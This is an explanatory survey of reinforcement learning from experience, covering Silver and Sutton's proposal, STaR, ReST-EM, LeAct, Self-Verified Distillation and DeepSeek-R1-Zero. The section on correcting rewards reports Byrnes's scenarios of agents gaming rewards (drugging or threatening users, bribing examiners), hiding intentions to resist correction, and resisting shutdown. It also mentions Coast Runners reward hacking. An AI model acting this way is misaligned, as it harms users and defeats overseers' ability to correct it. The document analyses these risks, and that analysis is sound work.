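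In AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first suspected that one of its most famous moves was a mistake. If they had been scoring moves in training, they might well have given it a low score, whereas the rules of Go reward a move that helps to win regardless of anyone's opinion. So human ratings limit a system to what people can recognise as good, which is more than they can produce but less than a grounded reward could find. How much less depends on the field, and Silver and Sutton don't estimate it.

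The paper makes its claim about synthetic data in a single sentence. Banerjee and colleagues' results fit the claim, since the returns from their synthetic preference pairs flattened quickly. But the claim applies only to fixed methods, which excludes a model that writes harder problems as it improves. The hundred million proofs that AlphaProof generated are synthetic data in the ordinary sense, but a proof checker tested each one and the program generating them kept improving.

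The proposal's weakest premise is that there will be enough signals to use as rewards. The paper lists more than twenty, from profit and sales to hunger and "likes", but a signal is only useful if it follows the goal closely and responds to what the agent does. The paper's example of an agent that reduces global warming, with measured carbon dioxide as the reward, meets neither condition well. The concentration in the atmosphere changes slowly and depends on billions of other causes, so the agent could learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular action had helped.

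In other cases the signal comes quickly but measures something slightly different from the goal. A Spanish exam is easier to score than a conversation with a neighbour, and an agent that trains a user for the exam may neglect conversation. The paper suggests using measurements from a materials simulator when the goal is a stronger material, but then the reward is only as accurate as the simulator. Other goals, such as fair legal advice or a moving poem, have no obvious measurement. The two-level scheme deals with these by asking the user. That may work when the user can experience the result, as with a cake or a headache, but human judgment limits the reward again when the user can't tell good advice from bad even afterwards.

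### Can people correct the rewards?

Silver and Sutton also present the two-level scheme as a safety measure. A classic worry is that an AI told to make paperclips will turn all the Earth's resources into them. They argue that signs of human concern could change the reward function long before that happened, much as people revise the goals they set for one another when someone exploits a loophole. They add that this would not guarantee perfect alignment.

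Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the scheme would fail dangerously. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents, not language models, will be the basis of the most powerful AI, but he objects to the rewards. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to increase sleep, or use threats to force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

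Byrnes thinks user feedback doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can exploit feedback like any other signal. An agent rewarded when people express happiness gains by forcing them to express more of it, or by altering them so that they do. Byrnes reads the upper level as a small learning system that picks weights for perhaps a hundred signals, though he stresses that he may have misunderstood a vague description. He argues that if every combination of those signals would lead a powerful agent to behave badly, choosing a combination cleverly doesn't help.

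He accepts that developers can fix faulty rewards today. They train an agent, switch it off if it does the wrong thing, and change the reward. In a well-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by circling instead of finishing the course. A developer could fix that by rewarding progress along the course. But an agent good enough at planning would foresee that the correction would interfere with its current goal and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. The method could work for years before failing, and by then the failure might be irreversible.

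A second difficulty is that an agent plans using its value function, a learned estimate of future reward that can be wrong about situations the agent has never met. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug. Their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but they stay away because of their learned values. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blunts the drug's effect. In reinforcement learning terms, they edit their own reward function to protect what they currently value. People may approve of that choice, but an agent that protected its goals in the same way would resist the corrections that Silver and Sutton are relying on.

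The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is his claim that every reward the scheme could produce would be bad. His examples are mostly simple combinations of measurements, while Silver and Sutton describe a neural network that also takes in what the user tells the agent. Byrnes replies that an agent would still game a learned reward, but in a different way, and he invites Silver and Sutton to write one down so that others can look for flaws. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects such failures to return in the next generation of AI because its reward functions will be code, not natural language. Silver and Sutton's paper contains no reward function specific enough to test. Silver has said on a DeepMind podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that getting this right will take an enormous amount of research.

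Byrnes also points out that rewarding an agent only for its effect over the next hour would give it less reason to seize resources or resist being switched off. But it would also stop the agent from pursuing the long-term plans that the paper promises streams of experience will make possible.

Silver and Sutton also offer the reassurance that physical experiments take time. Even a drug designed with AI needs trials in patients, which may slow AI self-improvement. This would cause real delays in medicine but much smaller ones in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an attempt in seconds. The paper's best examples of learning from experience come from those two fields.

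Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. These risks weaken the case that bad rewards can be corrected over time. If people can't follow an agent's reasoning, they can detect a bad reward only by its effects, which may appear only after months of a long-term plan.

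### Other views on what should replace human data

Ten months earlier, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a related argument in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They argue that a system must keep producing things that are both novel and learnable, and define both terms relative to an observer who watches the system's output and tries to predict what comes next. The output is novel if later items keep getting harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far, and learnable if seeing more of the history makes any given item easier to predict. Random static on a television is not learnable, because watching more of it doesn't make it easier to predict.

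Unlike Silver and Sutton's proposal, this definition addresses whether an agent is still making discoveries. An agent can collect experience indefinitely but stop discovering anything, for instance by repeating one high-reward routine, and its reward would not reveal the problem. Including an observer also gives people a different role. Hughes and colleagues care about discoveries that people can learn from, while Silver and Sutton welcome forms of reasoning that people may not be able to follow.

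Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave human data a much larger role in *The Second Half*, an essay published in the same month as Silver and Sutton's paper. Yao divides reinforcement learning into algorithms, environments and prior knowledge. He argues that researchers spent decades on algorithms, but that prior knowledge turned out to matter most, and that it came from language pretraining. With that knowledge, one general recipe could solve many tasks, so choosing the right problems and ways to measure success became the harder work. He also criticises tests that treat every task as separate, because a human software engineer gets better at working on a project by spending time in its code, while the agents he describes start afresh with each task. Yao thus wants something like Silver and Sutton's streams, but for agents that begin with human text.

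Sutton rejected that starting point when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025. He argued that a language model has no real goal, because predicting the next word does not change the world it predicts. He also argued that in ordinary use the model gets no feedback on whether what it said was right. Patel replied that imitating people could give a model the prior knowledge it needs before it learns from experience.

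Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to the disagreement a few days later in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*. Sutton often cites animals as examples of learning without a teacher, but Karpathy pointed out that a newborn zebra can stand and run within hours, too soon to have learned it by trial and error. Most of that ability comes from evolution. Karpathy described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution that produces something more like a "ghost", a statistical echo of human writing, than an animal. He still agreed with Sutton that dependence on a finite supply of human text is a weakness, and thought that researchers could borrow more from how animals learn.

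The zebra is a good answer to the claim that intelligence must start from nothing, which Sutton and his collaborator Khurram Javed don't make. In an interview on Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed has no objection to any amount of pretraining. They object that a model's parameters stop changing once people begin to use it. An assistant may keep notes about a user or read earlier messages, but the knowledge in its parameters stays the same. Sutton's examples of what continued learning could achieve are often physical. For example, nobody can teach a child to say "Paris" by specifying the muscle movements, so the child has to find them by trying.

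Sequoia's interviewers objected that squirrels don't prove theorems and that people learn to do so at school. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture as part of their experience. He thinks the missing skill is the ability to form new concepts from experience and then plan with them, as major discoveries require. His position is narrower than the slogan of learning without human data, and much closer to Yao's.

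Researchers have not settled on one route. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Genewein (2026) lists four ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. The Decoder reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at OpenAI and Anthropic, still expect substantial progress from language models.

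### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. It launched publicly in April with \$1.1 billion in seed funding, the largest such round in Europe, at a valuation of \$5.1 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

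The company's stated aim goes further than the 2025 paper, which allowed pretraining and relied on feedback from users. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills without relying on human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a system that uses no pretraining and discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs. They work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company, so their account is not neutral.

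A system that starts without human text still needs an environment to learn in, and someone has to build that environment. A Fast AI Jobs listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, advertises a software engineering post at Ineffable. If simulated worlds are to be the superlearner's main source of experience, their designers will decide what it can do and discover there. Human input would then come through the design of the environment instead of through text and ratings. AlphaZero needed only the rules of a board game, which fit on a page, but a world rich enough to teach science would require far more design choices. Ineffable is so far better known for its funding and staff than for published results.

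Sutton founded Oak Lab with Javed, his former doctoral student, in July 2026. Both had been working at Keen Technologies, the AI company of video game developer John Carmack. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sutton's view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

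Sutton rejects synthetic data more firmly in 2026 than he and Silver did in their paper, calling it "a big mistake" in the Sequoia interview. Javed objects that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Experts would first have to work out what data could teach this skill, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could start without them. Sutton adds that a program for generating data describes a small, simplified world and can't capture the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking.

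Both arguments draw on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to whichever part of the world it is in.

One of the interviewers pointed out that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and then adapted their systems to real roads, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and repair them whenever they failed to match reality. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience and correct them when predictions fail. The self-driving example still shows that human-built simulators can be useful when a team has enough engineers to build and maintain them. Javed's objection is that people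 can do this for only a limited number of problems, and it would apply to any simulated universes that Ineffable builds by hand.

Oak Lab's main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge when it trains on something new. Companies that update a model from its use can reduce the damage by pooling data from many users into one large batch, but an agent learning from a single stream has no such batch. Sutton proposes two remedies. In the first, the network learns a separate step size for each parameter, like the $\alpha$ in temporal-difference learning, so that a new example changes a few parameters and leaves most almost untouched. The second, an algorithm called continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random starting values, because ordinary training starts with this variety but gradually uses it up. Normal training then determines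 which of the new units are useful.

Javed doubts that developers could apply these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge, so they would have to train a new model from the start. He also says that the full ambition, a trillion parameters on 20 watts, is impossible with current hardware, since just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more power. Sutton estimates that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would make it about a hundred times better in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today could run on 20 by then.

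Sutton and Javed cite published work that is older than the company. The Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme, dates from 2022, and continual backprop appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Javed has also written a short paper on the big world hypothesis. Sutton hopes to combine the two remedies into a much better form of continual learning within the next couple of years.

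## STaR and ReST-EM: training on a model's own correct solutions

Three years before Silver and Sutton's paper, language models were learning from their own attempts in a simple way. A model tries many problems, a program keeps the solutions with correct final answers, and the model trains on those. People still supply the answer to each problem, but they no longer have to write a solution. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) believed their method, *STaR*, was the first to let a pretrained language model repeatedly improve itself with its own output.

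### One problem through the loop

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a base model, a set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples written by people. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. GSM8K was one of their datasets, so Beth's cookies can illustrate the steps, with invented model responses:

1. **Attempt.** The model sees the worked examples followed by Beth's problem, and writes its reasoning and an answer. Suppose it forgets that the batches are in dozens, divides 8 by 16 and answers one half.
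2. **Filter.** A program compares the answer with the correct one, 6. A match would put the whole solution into the training set. One half doesn't match, so the program discards the attempt.
3. **Retry with a hint.** The model gets the problem again, this time with the answer 6 in the prompt, and has to write reasoning that leads there. Working backwards, it may notice that 16 people with 6 cookies each need 96 cookies, which is eight dozen. If the new solution ends in 6, it joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
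4. **Fine-tune.** The developers train the original base model on all the collected solutions. They go back to the original each time to reduce overfitting.

The new model then attempts the problems again. If it has learned to convert dozens, it may now solve Beth's problem without a hint. The loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

The table compares STaR with two simpler ways of using GPT-J. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with five options each.

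| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR almost matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger that was trained on answers alone. Hints helped most with addition. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 32% after one round with hints. Without hints, it had to master numbers of one length before it made progress on the next.

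On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on the full set of human-written solutions, about twice STaR's score. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but GPT-J had far less to learn from, since it could produce accepted solutions to only 28.7% of the training problems, even with hints.

Explanations written by people aren't always good, though. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of CommonsenseQA answers, and the crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations over ones written by other crowdworkers. One version of the human dataset contains the explanation "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times. Zelikman and colleagues take the preference as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and don't claim that GPT-J reasons as well as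 a person.

### Why filtering is a policy gradient

Take the policy gradient from the first section, with a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no baseline. For $N$ attempts at a problem, the estimate becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

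Failed attempts are multiplied by zero, so they drop out of the sum. The remaining terms change the model to make the correct attempts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on those attempts changes it in the same direction, apart from details of how the loss averages over tokens.

The match holds only at the start of each round, because fine-tuning takes many steps on the same attempts while the model changes. Online reinforcement learning, such as the GRPO training behind R1-Zero, keeps collecting new attempts as the model changes. GRPO also pushes the model away from failed attempts, while filtering only ignores them. STaR departs further from the formula because it takes only one attempt per problem, choosing the model's most likely next token at each step.

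### Reasoning as missing data

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, reached a similar loop from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. The method alternates between inferring the missing part from the current model and refitting the model to what it inferred. Here the problem is known and the missing data is a text that solves it, including both the reasoning and the final answer. The aim is to raise the probability of a correct result,

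$$\log P(\text{correct}\mid x) = \log\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every text the model could write. Expectation-maximisation replaces it with two steps:

$$\text{E-step: } q(y\mid x)\propto r(x,y)\,p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x), \qquad \text{M-step: } \theta_{t+1}=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

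When rewards are either 0 or 1, $q$ is the current model's distribution with the incorrect texts removed. Sampling attempts and discarding the incorrect ones is therefore the E-step, and fine-tuning on the rest is the M-step. If both steps were exact, the average of this log-probability over the training problems would never fall from one round to the next, though it could still fall on new problems.

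Singh and colleagues called their method ReST-EM and tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models. They used 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS, where a program counts as correct if it passes the test cases. The model made 32 attempts at each MATH problem and 64 at each APPS task, without hints. The team kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate.

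ReST-EM raised accuracy on the MATH test by 5.94 percentage points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest. The gains on APPS were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The largest model's slightly bigger gains are encouraging because larger models start from higher scores, which usually makes further gains harder.

Later rounds helped less. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round, though the largest model's accuracy still rose from 41.0% after the second round to 41.9% after the third. Collecting three times as many solutions in a single round gave only 40.3%, so the benefit of repeated rounds didn't come only from having more solutions. On APPS, test performance fell in the second round while performance on the training tasks kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

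"Beyond Human Data" also compared the model's solutions with human ones. It took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human solution per problem and another copy on one of the model's own solutions per problem. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better. The rough GSM8K comparison for STaR had the opposite result, perhaps because PaLM 2 was a much stronger starting model.

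Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on the large model's solutions than on its own. The large model had solved more of the problems, so the small model had solutions to more of them to learn from.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

An answer filter accepts lucky guesses along with good reasoning. On a question with five options, a random guess passes a fifth of the time. On a CommonsenseQA question about where a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home, a STaR model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". This reasoning passes because the answer is correct.

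The problem gets worse as questions get harder. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for it. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that an attempt is really correct, and $\epsilon$ the chance that a faulty attempt passes the filter. If every correct attempt passes, the share of accepted solutions that are faulty is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

If 2% of faulty attempts pass, about 2% of the accepted solutions are faulty on a problem the model solves half the time, and about 66% are faulty on a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts. Human experts who rechecked accepted solutions for *Mining or Synthesis?* also found more false positives on problems that had needed more attempts, and language models acting as judges underestimated how common these false positives were. Sampling until a solution passes therefore collects the least reliable solutions on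 the problems where new solutions would be most useful.

Zelikman and colleagues saw this when they tried replacing hints with more random sampling. The written working for addition became nonsensical, and the model stopped improving. ReST-EM sampled with similar randomness and still improved, possibly because PaLM 2 was a stronger model and the answers to MATH problems are hard to guess.

Hints carry the same risk, since a model that is given the answer can repeat it without valid reasoning. In one STaR experiment, some training examples still contained their hints. Asked where Billy might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", the hinted answer. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM because, in early tests, hints led to many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect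 reasoning.

### Problems the model never solves

Without hints, a problem adds no training data until the model solves it at least once. ReST-EM's gains were largest on MATH problems that the base model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time. GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J, couldn't start STaR's loop on addition.

Even with online reinforcement learning, a model that improves on other problems often still fails the hard ones. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 training steps with GRPO, the model still failed all eight new attempts on more than 75% of them.

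Several 2026 methods therefore bring back hints in more careful forms. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes POPE, which gives the model the opening of a correct solution. The paper reports that the skills the model learns this way carry over to problems without hints. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints only for problems where every attempt failed. This second model is given one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and it receives less reward for a hint if the resulting success depends heavily on that hint.

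*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tests a related method, in which a teacher that can see the solution guides a student that can't. The researchers trained on questions that the base model had failed 12 times out of 12. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, known as pass@8, rose by 11.6 to 47.9 percentage points. But they measured this on the training questions themselves, and pass@8 was already between 7% and 24% before training, so the base model could already solve some of the "unsolved" questions and had failed them by chance.

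STaR's hint was only the final answer, which the filter needed anyway. These newer methods mostly need a full or partial solution, which is the input STaR was meant to reduce, although they need it only for the hardest problems.

Answer filtering, usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning, has become routine. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes it as common and cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) points out that the method discards wrong attempts that a model could learn from. On some problems, for example, a model repeatedly gives nearly the same wrong answer, which suggests a consistent misunderstanding that training could target.

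### LeAct: reasoning from silent experts

Some programs make excellent decisions but can't explain them, such as a poker solver that calculates how often to fold in a given position. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs to teach Qwen3-8B by having the model work out reasoning that would lead to the program's action.

This is a hinted retry with a stricter filter. The model sees a poker position and a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations. LeAct then takes the hint away and tests whether each explanation $z$ makes the model more likely to choose the expert's action $y$ in position $x$:

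$$\Delta(z) = \log p_\theta(y\mid x,z) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If the model normally folds with probability 0.3 and an explanation raises this to 0.6, then $\Delta$ is about 0.69. An explanation that lowers it to 0.25 gets a negative score. The method keeps up to two explanations with positive scores per position and trains the model to write them, followed by the expert's exact strategy. In one example, a good explanation points out that the player's card doesn't pair with the card on the table and that the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand. An explanation that only repeats that folding is best scores little or nothing.

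The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win against each trained model, so lower is better and 0 is ideal. Leduc Hold'em is a simplified form of poker. In "expert iteration", which is closer to STaR, the model reasons without a hint and is then trained on the attempts closest to the solver's strategy.

| Game and number of decision situations | Copying the expert without reasoning | Expert iteration | LeAct |
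|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em, 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc Hold'em, 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc Hold'em, 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice, 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |

A model can do well in the two smaller Leduc games by memorising the solver's table, but in the largest one memorisation fails and reasoning helps. LeAct also beat each of the other two models in Flop Hold'em, a game with about a billion situations, by around 0.06 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand.

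The explanations are only part of the reason. LeAct also trains on the solver's strategy, while expert iteration trains on the strategy the model itself chose. In a separate experiment on the middle Leduc game, choosing good explanations helped only when LeAct's target was the solver's strategy. LeAct scored 0.16 with that target but 1.06 with the model's own strategy, which was worse than expert iteration's 0.44.

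The robotics results are weaker. In these tasks a simulated arm stacks cubes, and the "experts" are successful runs by the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the 26 tasks that at least one of these models had solved, LeAct placed 35% of the cubes correctly in an average attempt, down from 54% before its main training. Only the best of its 64 attempts improved, from 82% to 89%. On 20 tasks that none of the three models had solved, its average rose from 48% to 58%.

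Yang, Shi and colleagues conclude that silent experts can supply reasoning data without human annotators or a stronger language model, but their experiments don't quite show this. Qwen3-8B was too weak at the games to start the loop, so frontier models wrote the first explanations, including 2,800 training examples for the middle Leduc game.

### Self-Verified Distillation: removing the answer key

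Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, keep STaR's basic loop but ask the model to do the filtering itself. They took about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming from a public collection, OpenThoughts, and threw away the answers. A Qwen3 model writes eight solutions to each question and then checks every solution in three ways:

- It guesses the question from the solution alone and compares its guess with the real question.
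- It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
- It judges whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model repeats each check five times, and a solution must pass every time. Training uses the first accepted solution to each question. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The average gain across two tests per subject was 8.4 percentage points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The paper's abstract gives figures twice as large because it adds the gains on the two tests instead of averaging them. The 0.6B and 8B models also improved on average in all three subjects, by 2 to 5 points.

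The filter accounts for much of this, but not all. Training Qwen3-4B on unfiltered solutions still raised average scores by 2.4 points in mathematics and 3.3 in science, but lowered them by 1.6 in programming. Filtering with a single question about correctness, also asked five times, raised the mathematics average by 4.9 points. Some of the remaining advantage may be due to chance. Repeating each check three times instead of five cut the gain on the 2026 AIME from 10.0 points to 1.7 and on the 2025 AIME from 7.0 to 3.6, but changed scores on the other four mathematics tests, including the 2024 AIME, by less than a point. Such an uneven effect is hard to explain by the number of checks alone.

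Lee and Liang warn that the method can reinforce a model's systematic mistakes. If the model misunderstands a concept when it solves a problem, it may repeat the misunderstanding in all 15 checks. Later methods that reward a model without using known answers have the same problem.

### The human inputs that remain

| Human input | STaR | ReST-EM | LeAct | Self-Verified Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
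| Pretraining text | Through GPT-J | Through PaLM 2 | Through Qwen3 and the frontier models | Through Qwen3 |
| Problems | Question sets; a program generates the sums | MATH and APPS | Games and robot tasks | About 88,000 questions |
| Answers | One per question | Answers or test cases | None for games; the solver supplies strategies | None in the training data |
| Reasoning examples | About ten in a prompt | A few in a prompt | None directly; frontier models write the first ones | None added |
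| Judgments of quality | None | None | None | Written criteria for the three checks |
| Verifier or environment | Answer matching | Answer matching and test runs | Game rules, solvers and a robot simulator | None for filtering |

Self-Verified Distillation still uses answer keys, but only to choose between versions of the model. Lee and Liang save several versions during training and compare their scores on tests with known answers. This takes far fewer answers than labelling the training questions would, and the same answers can be reused for every run.

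Once people have written a poker solver, it can supply LeAct with strategies for tens of thousands of positions without further human work, whereas STaR needs an answer for each new problem. But nobody knows how to build a solver for most of the questions people ask a language model.

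## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without reasoning examples

STaR and ReST-EM put a few human-written solutions in the prompt to show the model how to reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which had learned without such examples. DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. It then reintroduced human input to make R1, the version meant for users. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage between the two models.

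DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because it suspected human solutions limit what a model explores and leave out reflection and verification. It also expected a model that copies people's reasoning to pick up their biases and do no better than their examples. DeepSeek hoped a model rewarded only for correct answers would learn by itself to reflect and verify its work, and perhaps find ways of reasoning that people don't use.

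### A bare template and two rewards

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek placed every problem in the same short template, which describes an assistant that reasons, then answers, and puts labels around each part. The template contains no worked example or advice on how to reason.

Even a short prompt template has an effect, because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH problems to several base models. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of them to answer, but it answered more often with DeepSeek's template.

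Each attempt could earn two rewards of equal weight. A program determined the accuracy reward by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or running the model's code on test cases. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning inside the labels, and neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen language models exploit flaws in them during long training runs. It also tried reward models that score individual steps, the kind that PRM800K's labels can be used to train. It found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and concluded that labelling them by hand would not scale.

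### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same problem. The example in the first section subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

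DeepSeek used groups of $G = 16$. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +3.87 and the others get about −0.26 each, so a rare success has a strong effect.

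As before, the model learns nothing about accuracy from a problem if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed. Similarly, the format reward stops mattering once every attempt follows the format, because it adds the same amount to each attempt's reward and subtracting the group's average removes it.

Training then changes the parameters to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \rho_i=\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

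The ratio $\rho_i$ is the current model's probability of writing attempt $y_i$, divided by the model's probability of writing it when the attempt was generated. At first the ratio is 1, and the formula gives the same update as the ordinary policy gradient. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each batch, so the ratio moves away from 1. Clipping limits how much one attempt can add to the objective. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, a correct attempt adds nothing further once the model has become 1.2 times as likely to write it.

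The last term penalises distance from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set its weight $\beta$ to just 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged sudden changes without tying R1-Zero to its base model for the whole run.

GRPO takes less compute than PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning.

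### From 15.6% to 77.9%

Each training step used 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts and took roughly 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek puts the cost at \$202,000, assuming a rental price of \$2 per GPU hour and excluding pretraining.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the model's most common answer among several attempts was scored. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an early account, gives 71.0% for single attempts. The 77.9% figure comes from the revised version of DeepSeek's paper.) On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

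DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text extends to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME, so the model might have seen the problems. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten consecutive words with test questions or solutions, including about six million mathematical texts, but acknowledges that this doesn't catch paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO), held after the cutoff, is better evidence that it could solve new problems.

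The closest test of DeepSeek's hypothesis about human examples is a comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model using conventional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME and 43.2% on the CNMO, about half of R1-Zero's scores. But V3 is a general assistant that did not go through R1-Zero's long training on hard reasoning problems. The comparison shows that R1-Zero's training worked much better for mathematics, but not how R1-Zero would have scored if it had first been trained on human solutions.

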